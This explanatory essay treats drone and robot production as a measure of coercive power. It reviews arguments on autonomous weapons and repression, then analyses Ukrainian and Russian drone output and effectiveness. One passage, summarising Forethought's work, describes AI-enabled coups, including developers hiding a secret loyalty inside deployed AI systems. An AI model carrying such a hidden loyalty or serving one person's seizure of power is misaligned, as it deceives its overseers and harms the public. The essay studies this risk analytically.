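# Drone and humanoid robot production as a measure of the capacity to coerce

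## Why machine numbers matter for coercion

Coercive capacity is the ability to use force, or the threat of it, to make a population or an armed opponent comply. Governments have always relied on people for this, including police who patrol and arrest, soldiers who fight and occupy, guards, informers, and the officials who direct them. Drones and robots could take over part of that work. How much they take over depends on what each machine can do, but also on how many are built, how many stay in working order, and who gives them orders.

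### Rulers and the people they depend on

A ruler needs several hundred people to clear a square of demonstrators, and any of them can refuse, warn the demonstrators, change sides or ask for more money. He has to keep them content, which limits what he can order. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies are held back by "the need to have humans carry out their orders" (quoted in Magee).

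Heather Roff applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (March 2016), an essay on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. She asked what an authoritarian government would do with such weapons at home, while most writers on the subject then argued about war between states. She drew on the work of the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, who hold that leaders survive by satisfying a winning coalition (the supporters who keep them in office) within a larger selectorate (everyone with some say in who rules). Satisfying the coalition takes money, status and favours. A leader who could oppress its members cheaply and reliably would have much less reason to reward them. Roff imagined weapons linked to systems that track movements, online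 activity and faces. Such a force would need no rewards and would never grow dissatisfied, and the leader could use it to frighten members of the coalition into supporting him. She also expected governments that could not develop the weapons themselves to buy them, openly or on the black market.

Roff considered two objections. The first is that leaders need bureaucracies, which consist of people who want something in return. She agreed that this has been true of every regime so far, but replied that all of them relied on human beings to do the terrorising, so history offers no evidence about a regime that does not. The second is that terror rarely works for long. She conceded more here, saying that the outcome would depend on the type of regime, its technology and its access to free resources or foreign aid. Her argument therefore establishes an incentive to use machines for terror, but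 not how often this would succeed. It also depends on the machines doing the work "cheaply". A regime saves on loyalty only if it has enough machines and they cost less than the people they replace, and Roff gave no figures for either.

An unnamed commenter on Roff's essay proposed a nearer-term version, in which riot-control robots still need much remote human supervision. The operators could be fewer than the police they replace, their superiors could check on them through digital records, and they would not have to be willing to die. They could also work together in a few buildings, where a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators. The commenter added that robots might suppress a protest without creating martyrs, since a machine needs less protection than an officer and can rely more on nonlethal force.

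Suppose a regime relies on 20,000 riot police and replaces them with robots that each do one officer's work. If one operator can supervise ten robots, the regime needs 2,000 operators, plus guards and technicians, or perhaps an eighth as many people as before. On this view, the check that comes from a regime's need for people weakens gradually as machines arrive, long before robots can work without supervision. That is a good reason to watch production figures early.

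Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation, extends the argument to established democracies. Even dictators rely on others, Forethought observes, because soldiers, civil servants and workers each hold a share of power. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Someone planning a coup has to overcome both the loyalty and the expectation. Machines that fully replaced soldiers could remove the need to overcome either, if they obeyed one person. Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could bring this about:

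- Leaders could have AI systems built to be openly loyal to them.
- Developers could hide a loyalty to themselves inside systems that others deploy.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use, and perhaps build a military force with them in secret.

Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their effect after a takeover, since the new rulers could use machines to replace the strikers and eventually their own closest allies.

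All of this requires AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published in April 2025, and the two routes through loyalty also require governments or armies to deploy the systems widely. Forethought expects armies to be cautious at first but thinks military competition or a crisis could rush them. It also notes that a plotter would not need to automate a whole army, which lowers the number of machines needed.

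*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour. It adds that the need for labour is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. Regimes that depended entirely on human participation have still seized property and committed genocide. But according to the paper, that dependence left people some influence and caused systems that failed to meet basic human needs to collapse eventually. If this is right, the need for human cooperation sets an outer limit on coercion but gives people little protection well inside that limit.

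A related limit on war abroad is that some of the soldiers sent will die. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the number who die, which makes starting a war less politically damaging.

### Russell's argument from scale

In *Robots in war*, written for the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) called a system scalable if simply having more of it increases its impact. Rifles are not scalable in this sense, because a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, with something like a whole nation-state behind them. A few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. Russell worried mostly about mass killing, including by terrorists and criminal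 groups, but he added that such weapons are "well suited for repression, being immune to bribery or pleas for mercy".

The argument has a simple arithmetic form. Let M be the number of machines, P the number of people available to run them, and k the supervision ratio, the number of machines one person can oversee at once. The number of machines that can act at the same moment is then the smaller of M and k × P. With a million machines and 1,000 operators:

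| Supervision ratio | Machines that can act at once | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (each machine needs its own pilot) | 1,000 | People |
| 100 | 100,000 | People |
| 1,000 or more, or full autonomy | 1,000,000 | Machines |

When k is low, extra production adds little unless the government also recruits and trains more operators, but when k is high, production is the limit. Russell's case is the bottom row. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 article in Issues in Science and Technology, he said explicitly that the weapons could all be used at once because none of them needs individual supervision. He also excluded aircraft that humans pilot remotely, so his argument does not apply to a million drones that still need pilots.

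Software can replace a weapon's pilot, but people or other machines still have to charge the batteries, fit the explosives, move the crates and repair what breaks. Autonomy therefore doesn't justify Russell's further assumption that a million weapons would need no support personnel. This support is a modest burden for a weapon that flies once, but it could be a large one for a robot that patrols a street every day for years.

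Price and size matter as well. Russell told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that he feared small weapons more than robotic tanks, because a new American M1A2 tank costs around $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city. In the 2022 article he described a speculative quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) smaller than a tin of shoe polish and carrying three grams of explosive. A million of them would fit in a shipping container. According to the World Economic Forum (2022), full autonomy then still required quadcopters about 50 centimetres across, though special-purpose chips could shrink them.

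In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke considered how many machines a mass attack would need. They used an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre for killing 100,000 people with small autonomous drones. At $100 a drone and a 50% success rate, the attacker would need 200,000 drones costing $20 million, which Aguirre doubled to $40 million to allow for delivery. They doubted that anyone would soon have enough machines for a catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths. They cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Jane's that buyers worldwide would acquire about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

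That forecast predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and is now useful mainly as a record of how small the numbers once looked. Consumers bought around 5 million drones in 2020, and Maas and colleagues conceded that if that whole supply chain switched to making autonomous weapons, attacks on a catastrophic scale could become possible. They also conceded that a state facing a war with a strong opponent might expand production rapidly.

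### What one machine can do, and how many exist

Capability and number are separate questions, and an answer to either one can mislead. The table sorts four cases.

| | Each machine can do little coercive work | Each machine can do much coercive work |
|---|---|---|
| **Few machines** | A handful of camera robots on a campus | A single remote-controlled gun that kills a chosen person |
| **Many machines** | Thousands of drones in a light show | Millions of armed machines under one command |

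Russell notes that companies routinely stage light shows with more than 3,000 coordinated quadcopters, but nobody obeys a government because of these displays. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, with a machine gun whose operator was more than 1,000 miles away. Maas and colleagues recount that software reportedly corrected for a delay of over a second and a half between the operator's commands and the weapon. One such gun cannot hold a crossroads, let alone a city. The case that alarms people is a large number of armed machines. In March 2026, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* reported Amodei's warning about such a force. His reason was that soldiers can question or refuse an unlawful command.

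Multiplying the number of machines by the share of an officer's job each can do works only when the job can be divided among them. In that case, 10,000 machines that each do a tenth of the job equal 1,000 officers. But ten robots that can watch a street and cannot detain anyone are unable to make even one arrest. Weapons that can only kill are limited in a similar way. They can support a threat, and a threat can coerce, but much of policing consists of searching, restraining and escorting people, and telling who has complied from who has not.

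### What the counts measure

News reports often treat four different quantities as the same. Output is the number of units factories make. Capacity is the number they could make if fully funded. Shipments are the units that reach buyers. The fleet is the number of machines in working order at a given time.

Suppose a company has the capacity to build 100,000 robots a year, builds 40,000 because it lacks the money and orders for more, and ships 30,000 of those by December. A headline could use any of these figures. If output stays at 40,000 a year and each robot lasts three years, the fleet will level off at 120,000 at most, and lower once breakdowns are counted. An army that receives 100,000 single-use drones every month and uses them all before the next delivery never has more than 100,000 on hand, even though the factories make 1.2 million a year. A modest output of durable machines can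 therefore build up into a larger fleet than a much higher output of single-use ones.

The kind of machine matters for the same reason. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through a live video feed, and it usually destroys itself when it strikes. A ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle on wheels or tracks that armies use to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines or fight. Quadrupeds are four-legged robots bought mostly for inspection, security and research. A humanoid is a general-purpose robot with a human-like upper body. Some counts of humanoids include models on wheels while others include only those with legs, so two correct totals for the same year can differ widely.

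Most humanoids and quadrupeds are civilian products, but Forethought argues for including them because the safeguards for military systems should also apply to any group of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly repurpose as a military force. How quickly anyone could do this with present robots is a separate question, and a civilian robot should not count as a soldier merely because it has mechanical arms.

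### From factory to command

Drawing a conclusion about coercion from the number of machines made requires estimating how many are working, and then how much human work those machines replace. The number working is what remains after losses, wear and repairs, excluding machines in warehouses. The human work they replace depends on how much of the year they are on duty, how much of a person's job they can do and how many people they need to supervise and maintain them. If a machine gives a soldier a new ability but doesn't reduce the number of people the army needs, it adds to coercive capacity while the army remains as dependent on people as before.

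The last step is command, which factory statistics don't measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. If a ruler has a million machines and a thousand officers each control a thousand of them, he still has to persuade the officers, but if all the machines take orders from one control room, he may have to persuade only the people on shift.

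## Drone production in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia each make millions of attack drones, and their war is the best evidence of how quickly a country can build cheap armed machines once it needs them. The counts are rough because nearly all of them come from the two governments, whose officials use figures for output, capacity and plans interchangeably.

### Ukraine's output

Ukraine built about 800,000 military drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. FPV drones account for most of the growth. Ukrainian firms made 3,000 to 5,000 of them in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026).

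Deliveries to the army offer a partial check on production figures. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, expected the armed forces to have received 3 million FPV drones by the end of 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). The state's Defence Procurement Agency had supplied 2.4 million, and another 200,000 had come through an online purchasing platform that opened in July. The remaining 400,000 may have come from other buyers or not yet been delivered.

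| Year | All military drones | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 3,000 to 5,000 made |
| 2023 | 800,000 made | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million made | About 1.2 million delivered (from Shmyhal's ratio) |
| 2025 | At least 4 million made | About 3 million delivered |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | – |

Total output grew 2.75-fold in 2024 and about 1.8-fold in 2025. Meeting the 2026 plan would require growth at nearly the 2025 pace, or 3 million more drones than in 2025. The largest previous annual increase was 1.8 million.

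Ukraine makes far fewer machines of other kinds. It made 100,000 interceptors, which ram or blow up other drones, in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that factories were making about 300 long-range attack drones a day by August 2026 and aimed for 1,000. The army also received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, three times as many as the year before. Crews can reuse ground robots that survive a trip, so these robots add more to a standing force than their share of output suggests.

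### Why the capacity claims are higher

Officials and others have given much larger figures for 2026, and the figures describe different things.

| When | Who | Drones a year | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Serhiy Boev, deputy defence minister | 7 million, all kinds | Planned output |
| January 2026 | National Security and Defense Council | Over 8 million, FPV only | Capacity |
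| June 2026 | President Volodymyr Zelensky | About 10 million, all kinds | Forecast output for 2026 |
| July 2026 | Zelensky | 10 million, all kinds | Current output, or capacity |
| 2026 | Mstislav Banik, deputy defence minister | 20 million, all kinds | Capacity if allies pay |
| 2026 | Unnamed independent analysts | 5 to 6 million, aircraft and naval drones | Forecast output for 2026 |
| November 2026 | Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament | 8 to 9 million, FPV only | Forecast output for 2026 |

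The January capacity figure, from the council's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), is more than two and a half times the number of FPV drones that the army received in 2025. Part of the gap arises because capacity grew rapidly during the year, so it was higher at the end than on average. The rest is capacity that factories did not use because they lacked orders or parts.

Within a month, Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones went from a forecast to a claim about current production. On 16 June it was a forecast for the end of the year, according to Костенко (2026) in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*. On 15 July he said that Ukraine already made 10 million a year and would double this with foreign support, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026) in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. TechRadar's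 *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* (2026) then described the 10 million as manufacturing capacity, while quoting Zelensky as saying "We make 10 million drones a year."

Both of Zelensky's statements could be roughly true if in July he meant an annual rate. Suppose factories make 400,000 drones in January and raise output steadily to 1 million in December. They make 8.4 million that year, but their December rate is 12 million a year. While production is growing, multiplying the latest month's output by twelve always gives a higher figure than the total for the past twelve months.

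Banik gave his figure of 20 million to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from member states, while asking for money. TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026) reports that Kyiv wanted $60 billion in military support and investment for 2026, and that some officials spoke of more than 30 million drones a year within several years. Spare capacity is a good argument to make to donors, since it means that their money will quickly turn into weapons. It is also hard to verify, because nobody can inspect drones that have not been made. The unnamed analysts TechRadar cites agreed with the government about 2025 but expected only 5 to 6 million drones in 2026.

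A shortage of money cannot explain the whole gap. At $300 to $400 each, another 5 million FPV drones would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion, while the defence ministry put the cost of its whole strategy for 2026 at $120 billion. The 117 FPV drones that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025 cost more, about $1,000 each, but even at that price the extra 5 million would cost $5 billion, a modest share of the war budget. Shortages of parts, late contracts and competing needs must therefore also have held production down.

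Ukraine has beaten an ambitious target before. Zelensky recalled in July that people inside and outside the country had doubted his first plan for 1 million drones a year. Output was below that level in 2023 and more than double it in 2024. This makes the plan for 7 million in 2026 credible, but it is weaker evidence that Ukraine can reach 20 million, which depends on other governments' budgets.

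Ukraine's drone output for 2026 remains uncertain despite procurement figures from October. *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (UA.News, 2026) quotes a defence ministry statement that its procurement agency had contracted for four times as many drones of all kinds as in the whole of 2025. FPV contracts were up by 54%, and deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold. If the agency's FPV contracts in 2025 roughly equalled the 2.4 million drones it supplied, its 2026 contracts had reached about 3.7 million. But if the increase in deliveries refers to FPV drones and compares them with the whole of 2025, the agency had already received nearly 9 million. The ratios are therefore compatible with almost any estimate in the table. Assuming that the ministry counted units throughout, at least four-fifths of the growth in contracts came from drones other than FPVs.

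Some news headlines also misreport the figures. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) covers the same announcement, but the increase was 3.7-fold, which is a rise of 270%, and it was in deliveries rather than production. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reports Firsov's forecast, but its headline is in the past tense, as if the drones had already been made. Firsov, who serves in the army, gave the number in an interview, and it is not an official count.

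### Russia's FPV drones

Estimates for Russia vary even more.

| Who | Drones a year | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Denis Manturov, first deputy prime minister | 180,000 FPV (15,000 a month) | Output in 2023 |
| President Vladimir Putin | Over 1.5 million, all kinds | Deliveries to troops in 2024 |
| Ukrainian intelligence | 1.2 to 1.8 million, all kinds | Likely yearly output |
| Ukraine's General Staff | About 4 million FPV (calculated) | Output in 2025 |
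| Manturov | 5.5 million FPV (15,000 a day) | Capacity in June 2026 |
| Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief | 7.3 million FPV | Russia's plan for 2026 |
| Vasily Shpak, deputy industry minister | Up to 15 million, all kinds | Capacity in 2026 |

Manturov, who oversees the arms industry, said that Russian firms can supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they made in a month in 2023. Коммерсантъ's *Мантуров*, which summarizes the business newspaper's interview with him, correctly presents this as capacity. Life.ru's *Мантуров* instead presents it as production already achieved, and also repeats Shpak's figure of 15 million.

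In July the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said that Russian arms plants were running at full capacity in three or four shifts, according to Lenta.ru's *Российский министр рассказал о выпуске миллионов беспилотников* (2026). If this applied to every drone maker and Shpak's capacity figure was also right, Russia would be making 15 million drones a year, which even Ukraine does not allege. Either Shpak's figure is largely nominal, or many drone workshops are not among the plants Alikhanov described.

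Ukrainian accounts of Russia's drone production conflict. Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026) reports that Syrskyi said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, along with 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. That is 20,000 FPV drones a day, a third more than Manturov claimed Russia could supply. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that a month earlier the General Staff had said Russia's plan for over 7 million exceeded its 2025 output by 3 million, implying that Russia made about 4 million in 2025. But TechRadar attributes the estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds to Ukrainian intelligence.

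The low estimate may be out of date. Putin's figure for 2024 falls in the middle of it, and so does the rate he gave for FPV drones reaching the front that year, about 4,000 a day or 1.5 million a year. The General Staff said in April 2026 that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones on the battlefield for every Russian one. If the same ratio had held for the 3 million FPV drones delivered to Ukraine's army in 2025, Russia would have had about 2.3 million, which is between the two Ukrainian estimates. This check is crude, because the ratio describes drones in the field several months later and Russia may have stored some of its output. Still, it seems more likely that Russia was making several million a year by 2026 than fewer than 2 million.

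The highest numbers deserve more doubt. In November the European defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, cited a Ukrainian forecast that Russia would use about 10 million drones in 2026 and 20 million in 2027. Fakti.bg's *Russia plans to launch 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027* (2026) reports that he was presenting a plan to lend Ukraine more money and wanted Ukraine to match the Russian number. Valeriy Romanenko, a Ukrainian aviation expert, called the forecast "absolutely unrealistic" in Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*. He said such a total means little unless it separates FPV, reconnaissance and jet-powered drones. He added that FPV drones are hard to count because firms ship the parts in compact form to scattered warehouses and branches, where workers add the propellers, warhead and other systems.

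### Long-range Geran drones

Outsiders can check Russia's output of long-range drones more easily. The Geran is a one-way attack aircraft that Russia developed from Iran's Shahed-136, and the newest models fly 850 to 950 kilometres. *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (LB.ua, 2026) reports Ukrainian military intelligence's August 2026 estimate that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered Gerans and 2,800 piston-engined ones a month, and had 6,200 in stock. That rate of production is about 190 drones a day, or 70,000 a year. An analyst at Dnipro OSINT, a group that studies satellite images and other public evidence, told LB.ua that Russia was unlikely to exceed 200 attack drones a day by the end of the year.

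Launches give a rough lower limit on production, because Russia cannot keep launching more drones than it makes. According to Just Security, Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, so annual output of around 70,000 in 2026 is plausible. Launches in a single month are a less useful guide, because Russia saves drones for large attacks. Myronyshena (2026), in *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*, reported a warning from Ukraine's prime minister that Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November 2026, more than twice the monthly output estimated in August. To launch that many, Russia would need to have raised production, saved up jet-powered drones, or both.

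Russia's drone orders also exceed its output. Ukrainian military intelligence put the order for 2026 at more than 100,000 drones and described it as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). At the August rate, Russian factories would take about 17 months to make that many Gerans. Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to making 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that total output fell in July 2026 while factories switched to the jet models.

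The best independent evidence concerns Russia's plan to make another 500 tonnes of carbon fibre a year by 2029 at a plant in Tatarstan, east of Moscow. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reported the plan from leaked documents from Rosatom, the state nuclear company that owns the plant. A public tender describes the same project, and satellite images from May to July 2026 show workers preparing the ground, according to Báo Mới's *Nga có thể tăng gần 80% sản lượng UAV tự sát Geran*.

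David Albright, who founded the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, estimated that the extra fibre would be enough for 28,000 airframes, at about 18 kilograms of fibre each. That would be a 40% increase over the annual production of 70,000 that Ukrainian intelligence's August figures imply. News reports call it a 78% increase because they compare it with current production of 36,000 Gerans a year, but that figure is the monthly output of jet models alone multiplied by twelve. Russia would also need engines, electronics and workers for every extra airframe.

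There is no comparable evidence on FPV drones for either side. The figure for Ukraine's deliveries is the most reliable of these numbers, because the state has to pay for each drone, but it still depends on a minister's statement.

### How production grew so fast

FPV drones reached the front in large numbers in 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells. A small firm can assemble one from a frame, motors, a battery, a camera and a few circuit boards. More than 160 Ukrainian companies now make them. The 3 million drones made in 2025 average out to about 50 a day per company, which a workshop can manage. Actual output is more concentrated, because 40 to 50 firms lead a market of more than 500 makers of drones of all kinds.

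Private companies make about 90% of Ukraine's FPV drones, and the government buys the drones, pays subsidies and speeds up contracts. Just Security calls this "drone Keynesianism", after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued that sustained government spending could solve economic problems. State demand quickly made the business profitable. According to Euromaidan Press, drone companies lost about $46 million in 2022 and made a profit of $107 million in 2023 on revenue of $1 billion. In 2024 their revenue reached as much as $2.3 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each drone built that year. This average exceeds the price of an ordinary FPV drone because long-range models cost up to $400,000.

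Competition also helped firms change their designs. Engineers work alongside combat units and can send back a modified drone within weeks, whereas certification in the European Union can take years. Russia relies more on large state companies with long contracts. Just Security argues that this suits mass production of a proven design but makes it harder to respond when the enemy finds a new way to jam it. Russia has still moved faster in some areas, such as drones guided through an optical fibre, which electronic jamming cannot block. Some Russian units guide 30 to 50% of their FPV drones this way, while Ukraine's share is closer to 15%.

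Orders on this scale may not last. Just Security warns that if the war ended quickly, Ukraine would have an industry built to make 7 million drones a year and far fewer buyers at home. Ukraine has opened ten weapons export offices in Europe and offers customers its production methods as well as finished drones. Idle Ukrainian factories would make the foreign purchases that Roff expected easier, at least for drones that still need pilots.

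### Where supply fell short

Ukrainian units were still short of drones despite deliveries in the millions. The Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute, estimated in October 2025 that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. This estimate is hard to reconcile with deliveries of three million a year, or 250,000 a month, which would be enough to give 500 drones each to 500 brigades. Ukraine has far fewer brigades than that. Specialist drone units probably took a large share. Some drones may also have been in storage, under repair, or unfit for use when they arrived.

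Just Security reports that units sometimes wait months for equipment that is outdated by the time it arrives, and that some brigades rework up to half of their drones before using them. It blames unpredictable state orders and irregular foreign aid, which make it hard for firms to plan. The defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, said in October 2026 that more predictable contracts now let manufacturers organise production and order parts in advance. Even so, €15.4 billion in EU defence support for Ukraine, available until the end of the year, remained unused. Skilled workers are also scarce. More than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left Ukraine since 2022, and one large defence company in Kyiv has over 700 technical vacancies.

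The deepest weakness is the supply of parts. Almost 89% of Ukrainian drone producers depend on Chinese components. Euromaidan Press cites estimates by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, of how much of the demand for each part domestic firms meet:

| Part | Share from Ukrainian makers |
|---|---|
| Control communication systems | 70% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% |
| Flight controllers (the circuit boards that steady and steer the drone) | 25% |
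| Electric motors | 14% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% |

Assembling drones in Ukraine doesn't make the country self-sufficient. Making more motors at home would shift part of its dependence from motors to the permanent magnets inside them. Fibre-guided drones also need many kilometres of optical fibre.

Russia depends on China too. УНИАН's *Россия прячет производство "Шахедов" под землей из-за ударов Украины* cites a finding by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that China supplied 46 tonnes of the raw material for carbon fibre early in 2026. Russia is also building 42,000 square metres of underground space at its Geran plant in Tatarstan to protect production from Ukrainian attacks. Large plants are efficient, but they are easier for an enemy to target than scattered workshops.

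China could limit drone production in both countries by restricting exports of parts. Romanenko said China's new export rules cover larger jet and piston engines, some radio modules, brushless electric motors and the controllers that set motor speed. They leave out many other parts, including some navigation modules, cameras and microchips. He expected the rules to reduce supplies to Russia but not end them.

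### The United States and China

Euromaidan Press, citing Bloomberg, puts American production at 100,000 combat drones a year, one fortieth of Ukraine's output in 2025. Britain alone promised to send Ukraine at least 120,000 drones in 2026. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aims to buy cheap drones in quantity, but UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) describes one order under it for 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company. Ukraine's factories made more than that every four hours in 2025. The United States can develop such weapons quickly when it chooses, and produced its own version of the Shahed within months of studying captured ones, but it has not faced a war that made it order millions.

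TechRadar puts China's output at about 2 million drones a year, most of them civilian models for beginners. This may be too low, since consumers worldwide bought well over 2 million drones in 2020 and China is the main producer. A count of finished drones also doesn't measure what Chinese industry could produce in a war. Ukraine's army received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, which needed about 12 million motors at four per drone. If Ukrainian firms made 14% of the motors, more than 10 million came from abroad, and China was probably the largest supplier. China could keep such parts for its own factories instead.

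## What millions of drones have done to the need for soldiers

An FPV drone is closer to a shell than to a soldier, because it destroys itself on its first successful flight. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, Oleksandra Molloy (2026) reports that Ukraine's army used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. If nearly all of them were FPV drones, the army used at least 2.4 million of the roughly 3 million it received that year, and had no more than three months' supply left at the end of it. Molloy puts consumption in 2024 at only about 10,000 a month. That is hard to reconcile with deliveries of about 100,000 FPV drones a month that year, so the increase was probably much smaller than twentyfold.

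A year's output of FPV drones therefore does not add up to a fleet. Crews, control equipment and reusable drones last from one month to the next, so they matter more in judging whether machines have replaced soldiers.

### How many drones hit their targets

The most detailed public figures come from a single team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas, during which he kept statistics on its sorties:

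| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Other failures, such as crashes and flat batteries | About 10% (the remainder) |

The success rate falls to 20–30% if one includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. About a quarter of the drones had a defect that stopped them from taking off. A mortar or a reusable drone had already struck most of the targets, and fewer than one mission in ten achieved something only an FPV drone could do.

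Wider estimates of drones' success rates conflict. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), the Polish analysis that put a brigade's needs at 2,500 FPV drones a month, reports that accuracy rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, but also that jamming stopped up to 75% of both sides' drones in 2024. If jamming stopped that many, no more than a few in ten can have hit anything, so the 70% must exclude jammed drones. OSW adds that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, partly because of armour.

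Jajcay's team flew only radio-controlled drones. Both armies now use more fibre-guided drones, which can't be jammed, so losses to jamming have probably fallen since. But he notes that the fibre can snag on obstacles and doubles the drone's price.

### Drones per casualty

Ukrainian officials attribute most Russian casualties to drones, but their figures measure different things. The National Security and Defense Council credits FPV drones alone with 60% of the Russian army's losses. OSW attributes 70 to 80% of killed and wounded to drones of all types. In March 2026 President Zelensky put the drones' share at 90% of losses at the front, according to NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026). Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's figure of 95%, reported in Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), is a share of strikes, not casualties.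 The lowest estimate comes from Ukrainian military officials cited in Digi24's *Dronele ucrainene ucid acum soldații ruși* (2026), who put drones' share of Russia's losses of people and equipment at between a quarter and a half.

A rough calculation for 2025 starts with the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine's army expected to receive. For Russian losses, Digi24 cites an estimate of 416,000 by the Icelandic researcher Ragnar Gudmundsson. If FPV drones caused 60% of those losses, they killed or wounded about 250,000 people, and Ukraine received 12 drones for each casualty. Other shares give other answers:

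| Share of casualties due to drones | Casualties | FPV drones delivered per casualty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 104,000 | 29 |
| 50% | 208,000 | 14 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 12 |
| 80% | 333,000 | 9 |

Only the 60% share is for FPV drones alone. The others include casualties from reusable bombers, so they overstate how effective FPV drones were. The number of drones fired is also uncertain. At Molloy's rate of use, the army fired about 2.4 million, which would lower the central answer to just under 10. She also puts 2025 output much higher, at 4.5 million FPV drones, but OSW expected that number for drones of all kinds.

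Two other sets of Ukrainian figures give similar results. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces destroy as many Russians in Dec as Russia calls up* (2026) reports that drone units flew about 339,000 missions in December 2025 and caused just over 33,000 casualties. That is about ten missions per casualty, though many of the missions were reconnaissance flights. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* (2025) reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military for drone units, flew over 402,000 sorties in 100 days of 2025, nearly half of them strikes, and claimed 18,501 Russians killed or wounded. That is about 11 strike sorties per casualty.

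Both checks use the Ukrainian military's own records, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Kabachynskyi (2026), in *Ukraine’s Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025*, explains that a strike on a dugout with seven soldiers inside does not count unless someone records the bodies. This rule would make the totals too low. But units also earn points for verified kills and exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to claim as many as they can. The totals for casualties from all causes are no more certain. Digi24 quotes 35,050 Russian casualties for December, which would make the drones' share 94%. For September 2026, Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) gives 32,739 drone casualties out of 46,230, or 71%. Drone casualties barely changed between the two months, so most of the difference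 comes from how many casualties Ukraine attributed to other weapons.

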